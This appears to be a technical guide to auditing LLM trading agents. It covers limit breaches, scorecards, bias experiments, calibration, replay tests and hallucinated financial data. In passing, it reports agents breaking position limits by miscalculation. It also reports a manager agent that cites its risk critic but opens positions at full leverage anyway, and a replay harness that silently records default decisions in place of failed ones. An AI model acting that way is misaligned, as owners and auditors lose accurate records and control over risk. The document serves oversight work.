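DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 earned almost the same return, yet GPT-5.4 failed nearly three times as many windows. Most of GPT-5.4's and Qwen's failures concerned the 15% limit, which the models took into account but miscalculated. On 5 May, GPT-5.4 wrote that Solana made up about 13.7% of the account and that adding $600 would keep it below 15%. But $600 was about 6% of the roughly $10,000 account, and the position would have reached 19.4%. Two hours later, a second order, this time for $900, took the figure to 28%.

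Qwen put exactly 15% into Ether, the maximum allowed, and a price rise pushed the position over the limit the same day.

DeepSeek made the opposite mistake on 19 April. It stated that two positions had exceeded 15% when neither had, and sold some of each to correct this. The sales broke no rule, so a compliance check alone would have passed them. Zhao and colleagues also scored how well each model identified and explained the rules, and DeepSeek came fourth of five despite its high pass rate. An owner who relies on limits should therefore have ordinary software calculate the position each order would create and block any order that would exceed a limit, as AStockArena did.

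Among the four models with a valid comparison, organizing the model as a team raised returns for three by 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points and lowered Qwen's by 4.4. Drawdowns were larger for all four. On 11 May, Qwen's critic agent proposed halving two new positions and reducing their leverage from 2 to 1.5. The manager cited this advice in its decision but still opened both positions at a leverage of 2. A reviewer who counts how often a team consults its risk specialist should also check whether the orders change afterwards.

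### A scorecard for the decision process

Qu and Chen designed CLQT to find where an agent's process breaks down. It scores five qualities from the agent's records.

| Quality | What CLQT calculates |
|---|---|
| Coherence | How often proposed trades point the same way as the market signals, averaged with a language model's rating of whether the portfolio follows from the agent's analysis |
| Acuity | How much more closely proposed trades track informative signals, such as earnings surprises, than distracting ones, such as recent volatility |
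| Composure | Whether trading stays steady when the market becomes volatile, and whether the strategy stays consistent |
| Discipline | How often proposals respect the mandate before software corrects them |
| Reliability | The share of rounds completed, reduced for invalid or cut-off output |

In the year-long backtest, a Qwen3 agent had a Sharpe ratio of 9.82, about three times the next best, but it completed only 5 of 26 rounds because it kept calling the same tools until it ran out of space for text. It came last on the combined score. A DeepSeek agent with a Sharpe ratio of 2.99 came first, though no agent led on all five qualities.

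Strategy consistency has its own score, calculated each round as

consistency = ¼ × [(1 − style drift) + steadiness of turnover + agreement with signals + alignment with the mandate].

Each part ranges from 0 to 1. When the score falls below 0.7, the system warns the agent and halves the largest change it may make to any position. Style drift was close to zero for every model, but this may be due more to the surrounding software than to the models. Qu and Chen surrounded the models with a portfolio optimizer and fixed limits, and drift stayed near zero even when they removed most of the agent's other components.

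The agents were much less consistent with their own analysis. In the backtest, 58% of proposed trades matched the direction the signals suggested. The language model that rated coherence gave the portfolios an average of 2.1 out of 5. It found, for instance, portfolios with equal weights even though the agent had strongly preferred some shares to others in its analysis. Newer models in the live test did better on both measures, but the gap remained.

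The size of the gap means little, because guessing would get about half the directions right and the rating has no comparable baseline. The optimizer also caused some of the mismatch by altering the agents' proposals before the rating. But a second judge from another model family gave similar results, and a human rater who scored 50 rounds without seeing the judge's ratings ranked them similarly. The finding that the weights often do not follow from the stated analysis is therefore fairly well supported for these systems.

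The live test recorded some failures as decisions to hold. It covered 18 trading days in June and July 2026. When each model worked as a single agent free to choose its own steps, Gemini 3.5 Flash was recorded as holding on nine of those days and MiniMax-M3 on eight. Gemini had run out of tool calls before submitting a portfolio, and MiniMax had submitted output in an invalid format. After Qu and Chen changed how the system handled failed output, both models traded on all six remaining days.

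In the first week, both models traded on the first day and held on the next three. A trial that short would have suggested that they stop trading after one day, but the second week showed otherwise. The scores for composure and acuity also kept changing as the test grew longer, while the other three scores stayed fairly stable. A reviewer can therefore trust an early measure of reliability more than an early measure of how an agent reacts to volatility.

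### Habits that resemble human biases

Investors tend to sell shares that have gained value and keep those that have lost value, a habit known as the disposition effect. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) tested 14 models for this effect in simulated markets, most of which contained 20 copies of one model. Each agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares, and traded for 20 periods. Cash earned 5% a period and a share paid an average dividend of 0.7, so a share was worth 0.7 / 0.05 = 14 throughout.

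An agent whose shares were worth more than their purchase price was 5.0 percentage points more likely to be a net seller in the next period, or 3.9 points after adjusting for differences between periods and markets. Part of this reflected the agents' expectations about prices, as the two figures fell to 1.6 and 3.3 points when the analysis included their forecasts.

The effect is modest, although Ouyang and Sui call it pronounced, and their choice of purchase price may inflate it. They set the purchase price of the original four shares at 14, the true value, so an agent that had bought no more shares showed a gain exactly when the shares were overpriced and selling was the right decision. Controlling for forecasts removes only some of the overlap between gains and overpricing.

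The evidence that agents extrapolate is stronger. When the latest return was 10 percentage points higher, agents' forecasts of the return over the next ten periods were 4 to 6 points higher, even though the value of a share never changed. Prompts that encouraged agents to chase trends made price bubbles larger, while prompts that directed them to the share's value made bubbles smaller. Because changing an agent's prompt can change its trading habits, a reviewer should treat a prompt change as a change to the system.

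**Loss aversion and switching style.** *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) ran 32 agents on each of four models through the 2024 prices of five American stocks. Every ten trading days, an agent could switch between trading on companies' financial statements and on price patterns. Half the agents had prompts describing them as loss-averse. These agents scored higher than the others on a measure of sticking with a style after returns had worsened, and the difference was statistically significant for all four models.

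The experiment shows that models can act out loss aversion when prompted to, but not that they are loss-averse by nature, because the test without such prompts only compared random groups of agents with each other. The measure is also loose, since it counts any fall in return from one ten-day block to the next, even from a large gain to a small one. Other prompted traits had less effect. A tendency to follow the majority appeared only in Qwen, sensitivity to missed gains appeared only in GPT-4o mini, and no model reliably shifted towards using company accounts when prices departed from estimated values.

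*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) reports an experiment outside trading in which models and people chose between two options 100 times and saw the payoffs after each choice. The models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, picked whichever option had just paid more in 78% to 91% of choices, depending on the set-up, compared with 67% for people. After a rare large loss, the models avoided the risky option once and then mostly returned to it. Both models are now more than two years old, so the result may not hold for a current agent, but it is a reason to run the same test on one.

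*Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) found that models asked for investment judgements often kept their first view even as contrary evidence mounted. This looks like the opposite of the choice experiment's result, but the two are compatible. The choice experiment supplied only payoffs, while an investment judgement rests on written arguments, and a model that has already written down a view may defend it. An agent that trades on both prices and text could overreact to prices and underreact to text. AStockArena has its own check on whether successive judgements are consistent.

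Over the 50 days of LiveTradeBench, models kept recognizably different portfolio styles, some more cautious than others. Replacing the model inside an agent may therefore change how much risk the agent takes, even if its mandate stays the same.

### Are LLM traders more rational than people?

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same market as Ouyang and Sui but reached a different conclusion. They ran three markets for each of six models and 19 markets with people. Most models kept the price close to 14, while people produced large bubbles. The table shows the average squared distance between the market price and the true value.

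| Traders | Henning and colleagues | Ouyang and Sui |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.5 | 18.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 27.6 |
| Least accurate model | 26.4 (GPT-3.5) | 113.8 (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| People | 429.8 | Not tested |

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as human-like. Ouyang and Sui looked at patterns of behaviour and found habits that people also have, while Henning and colleagues measured the size of the mispricing. On that measure, even the worst model market in either study was about four times closer to the true value than the human markets, so LLM traders could share human habits and still make smaller errors.

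The gap between the two results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o remains to be explained. The markets in *Dissecting AI Trading* ran for 20 periods after three practice rounds, compared with 30 in *LLM Trading*, and the prompts differed. Ouyang and Sui also rounded every market price down to a whole number and capped the agents' forecasts at levels that rose with the market price. They told the agents that a share was worth 14, but this should have brought prices closer to that value, so it cannot explain the larger errors.

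Chance is another possibility. When Henning and colleagues mixed all six models in one market, prices stayed near the true value in two of three runs, but a clear bubble formed in the third. With three runs per model, a study could easily miss behaviour that appears in a third of runs. Neither study varied the design features one at a time, so the cause remains unknown.

The choice of model mattered more than either headline result suggests. In Ouyang and Sui's markets, Llama 3.3 70B had an error of 0.05, against 113.8 for its predecessor, Llama 3.1. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had an error of 0.25, against 49.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A general claim that LLMs trade rationally or irrationally is therefore of little use in judging one agent.

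Newer models also moved prices towards true value in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which mixed LLM traders with random traders. When the models had accurate information about the true value, prices moved closer to it as the share of LLM traders rose, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as two smaller models. Investors in real shares don't know the true value, so good behaviour in these markets shows that a model can use a known value, which is much easier than estimating one.

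### Stated confidence and position size

Many agents state how confident they are in a trade, and some use that number to decide how much to buy. If the number is too high, the agent buys too much and can lose money even when its forecasts are good.

Suppose an agent makes a series of bets that each double or lose the stake, and it is right 60% of the time. The Kelly criterion, a standard rule for maximizing long-run growth, sets the stake at

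share of the account = 2p − 1,

where p is the chance of being right. With p at 60%, the agent should stake 20% of its account, which then grows by about 2% per bet. If the agent believes it is right 80% of the time, it stakes 60%. The account then shrinks by about 8% per bet, even though the agent still wins three bets out of five.

Overconfidence of this sort seems common. *KalshiBench* (2025) asked five leading models of the time for probabilities on questions from Kalshi, a prediction market, and found all five overconfident. In Ouyang and Sui's market, agents also traded on their forecasts, so errors in those forecasts would affect their orders. An agent that expected the next price to bring a return 10 percentage points higher was 5 to 7 percentage points more likely to be a net buyer.

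In the first season of Alpha Arena, in autumn 2025, the organizer, Nof1, gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two weeks. Four ended with heavy losses. Nof1 reported that the models' stated confidence did not track their trading results. Six accounts over one short period are not enough to rule out that confidence is sometimes informative, but these results give an owner no reason to use it to set position sizes.

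An agent can also propose larger trades while doing less analysis to support them. Qu and Chen removed an agent's news, market analysis, memory and reflection. The reduced agent wrote about half as much analysis as the full agent and weighed half as many signals, yet it proposed the largest trades of any version tested. Fixed limits cut the orders back, so the portfolio looked no more concentrated than usual. A reviewer has to compare proposed orders with executed ones to notice such a change.

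To check an agent's confidence, a reviewer can group its decisions by the confidence it stated and count how often each group was right. The expected calibration error summarizes the result:

calibration error = Σ (share of decisions in the group × |stated confidence − share that were right|).

If an agent assigns 80% confidence to half of its decisions and 60% of those prove right, and assigns 60% confidence to the other half and 55% of those prove right, the calibration error is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 5 = 12.5 percentage points. The reviewer must decide beforehand what "right" means, for example that the stock beat the index over the next five days. Small groups give rough estimates, since with 50 decisions in a group, the proportion that were right has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

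### Warning signs a reviewer can compute

Ordinary account records show most of the behaviour described above. The exception is a departure from the plan, which a reviewer can detect only if the agent states its exit conditions when it opens a position.

| Sign | Calculation | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Rising turnover | Half the sum of all changes in portfolio weights caused by trades, per window | New cash, or a change in the index the agent follows |
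| Rising concentration | Largest position after the trade, and the sum of squared weights | A price rise in a share the agent already held |
| Exits that depart from the plan | Share of sales made before any stated exit condition occurred | New information that the agent recorded before selling |
| More risk after losses | Average new exposure, relative to account value, after losing windows compared with winning ones | Leverage that rose because the account shrank |

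**Turnover** is more informative when tracked over time and against market volatility than as a single figure, because a daily trader and a quarterly investor differ by design. CLQT measures how much an agent's trading increases when the market becomes volatile, and for most agents in the backtest it barely increased. An agent that starts to trade more on volatile days may be reacting to noise, and it pays transaction costs on each trade.

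**Concentration** can be measured by the sum of squared portfolio weights, which is 0.1 for ten equal positions and 0.5 for two. Its inverse gives the effective number of positions, so an account with 70% in one stock and 10% in each of three others has about two. The calculation should include every pending order. GPT-5.4's two Solana orders in LIVEMACE show how an agent can exceed a limit by adding to a position in steps that each look small.

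**Exits.** Suppose an agent buys at $100 and states that it will sell at $90, at $120 or after the next earnings report. If it sells at $104 before the report, the exit departs from the plan. One such exit may be sensible, but if the agent mostly sells early when it has a gain and holds on when it has a loss, it shows the disposition effect.

A reviewer can check whether an agent sells winning positions more readily than losing ones by using a measure from Terrance Odean's 1998 study of human investors. On each day with a sale, the reviewer counts the positions at a gain that the agent sold and those it kept, then does the same for positions at a loss. If the totals for a quarter are 30 of 100 gains sold and 15 of 100 losses sold, the difference is 15 percentage points. An agent with a mandate to take profits at a set level will score high even if it has no bias.

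**Risk after losses.** To test how losses affect the agent's risk-taking, the reviewer has to define a loss before seeing the data, because choosing the definition afterwards makes it easy to find a pattern. A loss could be a fall below the purchase price, below the account's peak or since the previous window. *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this reference point has no unique definition and shifts with trading history.

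An account's leverage can rise without any action by the agent, so only new orders show that the agent chose to take more risk. For example, an account worth $10,000 that holds $20,000 of shares has a leverage of 2. If the shares fall by 10%, the account is worth $8,000 and holds $18,000 of shares, so its leverage is 2.25.

Before calculating these measures, a reviewer should separate deliberate holds from windows in which the agent failed to produce a valid decision. Otherwise an agent that keeps failing will appear stable because it shows low turnover and few departures from its plans.

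No study has yet established what level of any of these measures predicts later losses, so the best comparison is with the agent's own behaviour during a trial period. The reviewer can set each threshold at the level the agent exceeded in 5% of trial weeks. With four independent measures, at least one will then exceed its threshold in about 19% of normal weeks, and two or more will in about 1.4%. Two alerts in one week therefore deserve much more attention than one, although turnover and concentration often rise together when an agent makes a single large trade.

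## Testing whether the agent repeats its decisions

A trajectory records a single run of an agent. If the agent could as easily have bought on a day when it held, a second run from the same starting point might have produced a different account and different warning signs. To test whether the agent repeats its decisions, a reviewer gives it the same inputs several times and compares the results.

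### Why identical inputs can give different trades

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software then draws one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 1 the software uses the probabilities unchanged, and at 0 it always takes the most probable token. If the model assigns 55% to "buy" and 45% to "hold", an agent at temperature 1 will hold in nearly half its runs, while one at temperature 0 should buy every time.

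Setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee that an agent will give the same output for the same input. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A vendor's server processes many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change that order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) cites research that attributes much of the variation users see to batch size. The differences are tiny, but *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they matter for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding can therefore change which word the model picks when the top candidates are close in probability, and one changed word early in a long chain of reasoning can change everything after it. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini still gave different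 outputs about a quarter of the time at temperature 0.

Many reasoning models do not let users control the temperature. OpenAI's GPT-5 family accepts only temperature 1, as Soleimani (2026) notes in *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline*. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts a temperature but ignores it, according to company documentation quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026). *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes software that eliminates numerical variation, so outputs are identical whatever else is in the batch, but customers of a hosted model can use it only if the vendor does.

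The agent's tools are another source of variation. A price query can return a different figure a minute later, and a repeated news search may find an article published since the first search.

The vendor may also replace or alter the model without telling customers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses to which customers send requests, at ten vendors every hour for more than four months. It requested a single token each time and checked whether the token probabilities had shifted. The results suggested that undisclosed changes are pervasive, for both open and closed models, though there was no list of true changes to check the detections against. Vendors have ordinary reasons for such changes, including safety, cost and infrastructure (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026). A regulated firm's compliance documents may therefore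 describe a model that no longer answers its requests, as *Silent Updates* (2026) points out.

A firm can detect changes in the agent's decisions by replaying a fixed set of past decision windows on a schedule and before every announced update. It should look at individual windows as well as the average, because a newer version can improve overall and still do worse on particular tasks. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) adds that detecting a change is not enough, so the firm also has to decide in advance how to respond, for example by stopping new orders until someone has reviewed the differences.

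### How far identical runs can drift apart

*AlphaForgeBench* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) measured how much this variation affects trading. Six models traded Bitcoin once a day through 2025. Each day, they received the past 30 days of prices with common technical indicators and answered buy, hold or sell. A buy put the whole account into Bitcoin, a sale took all of it out, and trades cost nothing. Each model traded the full year five times at temperature 0 and five times at 0.7. The table shows the results at temperature 0.

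| Model | Average agreement between two runs | Days on which the five runs were not unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | Not reported |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 66% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 76% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36–48%, depending on the pair | 96% |

Returns varied widely between runs of the same model. Claude's cumulative returns ranged from about −30% to +10%, and GPT-5.2's from about −20% to +5%. One Gemini 3 Pro run lost nearly half the account, while others roughly broke even. Raising the temperature to 0.7 left GPT-5.2's agreement at 88% but reduced DeepSeek's to 68%.

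The all-or-nothing trading rule exaggerates the spread in returns, since the returns of an agent that moved a tenth of its account at a time would vary less between runs. Some disagreements also had no effect, because a buy order does nothing when the account is already fully invested. However, the agreement rates make models that mostly hold look more consistent than they are, and GPT-5.2 held on more than 80% of days. Two agents deciding independently, each holding on 80% of days, buying on 10% and selling on 10%, would agree on 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66% of days by chance. A reviewer should report agreement separately for the days on which at least one run traded.

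*Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* also measured how often decisions repeat, using five models that traded synthetic prices over 24 periods. It compared 450 pairs of runs that began with the same prompt but had different execution rules. The first responses, which execution could not yet have affected, matched in only 45% of pairs, and the full series of decisions matched in 20%, or 89 pairs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which almost never traded, accounts for 90 of the 450 pairs and may account for nearly all of the 89 full matches, so the models that did trade may hardly ever have repeated a full series.

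Comparing agents on one run each is risky because the same agent's results can vary this much between runs. In *Business Arena* (2026), where models ran a simulated business ten times each, 35% of the variation in final scores was between runs of the same model. The average of five runs had a reliability of 0.89, on a scale from 0 to 1, as a measure of a model's performance. The formula behind that figure gives about 0.63 for a single run.

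### A replay test, step by step

A replay reruns a past decision under stated conditions and compares the result with the record. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) sets out a protocol for financial agents in general. For an investment agent, it would work as follows.

1. Fix the configuration: the input, model, prompt, tool definitions, stopping rule, and the software that extracts a decision from the model's text. This includes the positions, cash and notes with which the window began. The tester should log the settings that the system really sent to the vendor. Khatchadourian's logs showed a temperature of 0 for the Claude models, but the requests had left the setting out.
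2. Freeze the tool responses, so that a query for Monday's price always returns the same figure. Playing back a recording is not enough, because the agent may ask for something it did not request the first time, and the tester needs a rule for such queries. Anything the agent can change must return to its starting state before each attempt.
3. Run the window several times and keep every attempt, including errors and retries. If the agent gives no valid decision, the record should show that. Khatchadourian's software filled in a default decision instead, and nobody can now tell the defaults from real ones.
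4. Compare the attempts at a stated level, from the table below.
5. Read the cases that changed, because a count of differences does not show whether any of them mattered.

| Level | What the tester compares | A difference it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The final action | One run buys and another holds |
| Set of tools | Which tools the agent used | Only one run opened the company's accounts |
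| Order of tools | The sequence, including repeats | One run checked the news twice |
| Arguments | What the agent asked each tool for | One run looked up the wrong company |
| Results | What each tool returned | The same query brought back a revised figure |

If two runs' tool calls match in arguments and results, the runs also used the same tools in the same sequence. Two runs can make identical queries and still end in different trades, so the tester has to compare decisions separately. The tester also has to decide how close two trade orders must be to count as the same, for example whether an order for 1,000 shares matches one for 1,010.

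If the agent's tools return live data during the test, the test measures variation in the agent and the data together. This helps an owner who wants to know how results might differ in practice, but the owner cannot tell whether the agent or the data caused a difference.

The simplest summary is the unanimity rate,

unanimity = (1 / N) × Σ u(q),

where N is the number of cases and u(q) is 1 if every run of case q gave the same result at the chosen level, and 0 otherwise. This rate depends heavily on the number of runs. Suppose an agent gives one answer with a probability of 90% and another with a probability of 10%, independently each time. The chance that k runs all agree is

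0.9^k + 0.1^k,

which is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. The agent is equally consistent in both tests, so unanimity rates are comparable only when the number of runs is the same. A few matching runs are also weak evidence that an agent always gives the same answer. The tester would need 29 runs of this agent for a 95% chance of seeing both of its answers.

### What matching decisions can hide

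Khatchadourian applied the comparison to 2,957 recorded runs on two synthetic tasks, neither of which involved trading. In one, an agent decided whether to dismiss, investigate or escalate an alert about a transaction. In the other, it decided whether to repair, quarantine or escalate a faulty data record.

Claude Sonnet 4 worked through 50 of the data cases three times each. It repeated its decision on 84% of cases, its set of tools on 56%, and its sequence of tools on 26%. In one case, a record had a negative trade price. All three runs quarantined it, but only one called the tool that alerts a human. On the transaction alerts, by contrast, GPT-OSS 20B repeated its sequence of tools more often (92% of cases) than its decision (86%).

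Newer models show the same gap. In July 2026, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran two of them through 50 cases of each task, again three times each. It measured the share of runs that matched the most common result for their case. This is more lenient than requiring all three runs to agree, because two matching runs out of three score 67% instead of zero. The figures are therefore not comparable with those for Claude Sonnet 4.

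| Level | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Order of tools | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Order, arguments and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

Part of the gap comes only from wording, because an exact comparison counts a rephrased reason for escalating a case as a change. Other differences affected what the agent knew. In one case, Claude searched the history of earlier fixes with one phrase in the first run and a different one in the next two. The first search found nothing, while the others returned a record of 50 earlier cases.

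**Incomplete records.** All these comparisons assume that the log contains everything the agent did. *DFAH-Bench* tested incomplete logs using 48 runs in which two small models had repeated their decisions and tool calls perfectly. Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from every record in one version and all the calls in another. Agreement stayed at 100% both times because the damaged records still matched each other. They all passed a file-format check. A check for required tools flagged only half of them, because the other cases could be solved without tools.

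Comparing each record with a separate log, written as each tool finished, caught every deletion. But the same program produced both, so a fault that affected both would have gone undetected. For a trading agent, the broker keeps its own record of orders, and a data vendor may keep one of queries. An auditor should check the agent's log against these independent records before calculating any agreement rate.

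### Does it matter whether an agent repeats itself?

An agent can make the same mistake in every run. One of the small models in *DFAH-Bench* was required to escalate any discrepancy of 1,000 cents or more. In all three runs, it found a discrepancy of 2,000 cents and chose to investigate instead. *DFAH-Bench* also compared two automated gates that judged whether a banking agent's proposed actions complied with explicit rules. The more consistent gate gave its most common verdict 98.7% of the time, but only 54.5% of its decisions matched the rules. The other gave its most common verdict 93.1% of the time, and 82.6% of its decisions matched the rules.

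Consistency does not seem to predict good trading either. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) replayed 416 scenarios from a live trading platform on several leading models. The models differed sharply in how consistent their choices were, but the quality of their decisions did not differ significantly. However, the test may have had little chance of finding a link, because the platform's agents had shown no skill at predicting whether prices would rise or fall.

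Repeatability matters to auditors because they often check a result by performing the work again. If an agent bought shares in March but holds when that window is replayed, the auditor cannot tell whether the difference comes from chance, a vendor's update or a false record. Repeatability also matters to owners. Claude's five Bitcoin accounts had the same instructions and data, yet their returns differed by up to about 40 percentage points, and an owner with one account would have received just one of those returns.

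Only the model's own responses are hard to reproduce. If the firm has stored them, an auditor can feed them through the rest of the system and check the risk limits, order sizes and accounting exactly. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* reused stored responses in this way to isolate the effect of execution, and found that a harsher execution simulator lowered total returns by 1.7 percentage points on average.

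An auditor can replay the model's part of a decision to see how often it makes the same choice. If the model also buys in 18 of 20 replays, the recorded purchase was typical. If it buys in only two, the auditor should first check whether the model, data or settings have changed since the original decision. A rare decision may still have been a good one, but the owner should know that the agent would usually have done something else.

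Stored responses fit only the path that the agent originally took. *The Replay Gap* (2026) tested switching an agent's model early in a task and scoring the new model against the old logs. Between 92% and 97% of the later decisions were scored against situations that would never have arisen. To compare a new model over many windows, a firm has to restore the account to its state at the starting point and let the new model run forward.

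### Making decisions more repeatable

Averages vary less between runs than single outputs do. When Soleimani had a model generate about 840 economic stress scenarios twice, individual scenarios differed, but the resulting estimates of portfolio risk, expressed as multiples of a baseline, agreed to within 0.007. A trading agent acts on one output at a time, so it benefits from averaging only if it combines several outputs before placing an order.

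Voting is the simplest way to make an agent's decisions more repeatable. If each run gives the same answer with a probability of 90%, the majority of three independent runs gives it 97.2% of the time. If each replay uses this vote, the chance that all three replays agree rises from 73% to 92%. Voting doesn't make an agent more consistent if it is evenly split between two answers, and if the usual answer is wrong, voting makes the error more consistent. Voting also adds little knowledge when all the voters use the same model. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) cites a finding that ten such agents have the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters.

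In *TRUSTTRADE*, Li, Gonsalves and colleagues (2026) instead used different models and looked for agreement on the evidence, not the trade. Several models write separate reports on a company's accounts, market data, news and public sentiment. The system gives more weight to claims that appear in several reports, and one model then makes the decision. On three large technology stocks in early 2024, this raised the average return from roughly 10% to 26%, while the maximum drawdown rose from about 3% to 8%. Return and drawdown grew by nearly the same factor, so the agent may simply have taken larger positions.

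The study also reports better consistency between the intermediate and final decisions within a run, but this does not show that a second run would end in the same trade. Li, Gonsalves and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can suppress a correct claim that only one model produces, which is a serious weakness when news has just broken and few sources have reported it.

**Writing the strategy in code** removes the model from daily trading. In the main part of *AlphaForgeBench*, models wrote five programs for each of 903 strategy descriptions. A finished program gives the same signals from the same prices every time. The five programs for a description also performed similarly, typically varying about a tenth as much as different strategies did. On the 270 descriptions tested at two temperatures, each model's average Sharpe ratio differed by less than 0.008 between them.

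A fixed program is probably the best choice when the strategy depends only on prices and other structured data, because a reviewer can read and test the program before it trades. But it cannot interpret an unexpected announcement, and the ability to do so is a main reason for using an LLM. It will also repeat any error in its logic until someone notices.

**Letting the model propose and a fixed rule decide** keeps the model involved. Qu, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Propose, Don't Judge*, applied this to investment factors, which are rules that score every stock in the hope that high scores predict high returns. An LLM proposed the factors, and a statistical procedure that it could not alter accepted or rejected them. The procedure gives each factor one unit of imaginary capital and bets on it every day after its submission:

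capital = (1 + λ₁X₁) × (1 + λ₂X₂) × …

X is the correlation between the factor's ranking of stocks and their returns that day, and λ is the stake, which the procedure sets before the outcome is known. If a factor has no predictive power, its capital does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 times the starting amount is at most 5%. Because the model can submit many factors, the actual threshold is higher, and the capital of the first factor accepted must reach 40,000 times its starting amount.

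In simulations on ten years of Chinese share prices, the procedure accepted about 12 to 13 factors per campaign that turned out too weak to cover their trading costs. Three laxer procedures, modelled on common practice, accepted 37 to 78 when the same kind of LLM made the proposals. When only the days after acceptance are counted, which is fairer to the laxer procedures, they still accepted 2.6 to 4.9 times as many weak factors as the strict one.

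The model may propose different factors on a second run, but an auditor who has the proposals and market data can reproduce every verdict. However, accepting a sound factor took about 500 trading days, and the resulting portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 0.33 to 0.50 after costs, compared with 0.59 to 0.77 for a portfolio that included every proposed factor. Waiting two years to approve a whole agent would be impractical, since its vendor may change the model in the meantime. The wait is more tolerable for a factor, which stays the same even if the model that proposed it changes.

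## Verifying the data behind each decision

An agent that makes the same trade in every replay may be using the same false figure each time, so someone has to check the data separately. Hallucinated data are figures, events or sources that appear as fact in a model's output but are not in its source material. An agent can also err by using a real figure for the wrong company or year, or news that someone altered before the agent retrieved it.

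### How false data enters a decision

In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from the Spanish securities regulator CNMV, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) sorted such mistakes into 22 types. Once a month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 companies in Spain's Ibex 35 share index. The first three examples and the fifth in the table are theirs. A rationale is the explanation an agent gives for its decision.

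| What goes wrong | Example | How it shows in the records |
|---|---|---|
| The model invents a figure or source | A closing price of 18.40 that appears in no available data | No stored document or tool response contains the figure, or the cited document does not exist |
| A real figure belongs to another company or period | Accounts of Amadeus Fire, a German staffing firm, in an analysis of the travel technology company Amadeus IT Group | A stored response contains the figure, but for a different company or date from the one in the rationale |
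| The figure is out of date | A final score from an earlier answer, next to new calculations that give a different one | The figure matches an old record, and a newer value was available |
| The model recalls a figure from training and presents it as retrieved | Last year's revenue, attributed to a report that the agent never opened | The log contains no request that could have returned the figure |
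| A tool call fails and the model fills the gap | A zero in place of missing earnings | The log shows an error or an empty response, but the next calculation contains a number |
| Someone alters the feed | The invented "NVDA upgraded" headline | The rationale matches the agent's input, but the input differs from the publisher's original |
| The agent has a false view of its holdings | Nine Apple shares that the agent sold the day before | The broker's records show a different position |

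A figure the model invented and one it remembered from training look alike in the log, because no tool returned either. A reviewer should count both as unsupported, even if the number turns out to be right. The model's memory ends around its knowledge cutoff, so an agent that relies on remembered figures will eventually trade on old earnings. In a backtest, relying on memory causes look-ahead bias.

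A reviewer can easily recognize a value that the model filled in after a failed data call, but only if the log includes failed calls. If the system stores only successful responses, the reviewer sees a number without a source and cannot tell that the data service was down.

An altered feed can be hard to detect from the firm's own records, because the agent's input, notes and rationale may all agree with each other. The reviewer needs a copy of the original data from a source outside the firm. Asking a model whether a story looks false is a poor substitute. In *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026), a benchmark of altered financial news, models did substantially better when they could compare a text with its original than when they saw only one version.

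### How often models get financial facts wrong

No published error rate applies to trading agents in general. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk chose not to give one because the rate depends heavily on the prompt and the model and varies by chance. They report that the chatbots made fewer mistakes with updates but still had recurring problems with retrieval, interpretation and calculation in January 2026.

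*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) split models' answers about American earnings reports into single claims and counted those that the source contradicted or did not support. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, 18.6% of its claims failed this check. In a separate set of answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, figures that the model had to calculate, such as profit margins, failed most often (28.4%), followed by comparisons between companies or periods (22.1%) and specific values, such as total revenue (19.7%). These models are old, and current ones probably make fewer such errors, but the order is still a sensible guide to what a reviewer should check first.

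The complete FinGround system searches for evidence, checks each claim and rewrites those that fail. It reduced the share of failed claims from 18.6% to 3.6%. Better search accounts for part of the reduction, since GPT-4o's rate fell to 11.3% when it received the same documents. But the final answers were correct only slightly more often (75.1% compared with 73.4%). An answer made up of supported claims can still be wrong, for instance if it gives operating profit when the question was about net profit.

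A second model assigned to check the first one's work may miss its mistakes when the source documents are long. In *PHANTOM*, Ji, Seyler and colleagues (2025) gave models questions about financial filings, each with a correct or a false answer, and placed the relevant passage in documents of different lengths, up to about 30,000 tokens. Models without special training had severe difficulty recognizing false answers about long documents. PHANTOM measures how well models detect errors, not how often an agent will make them.

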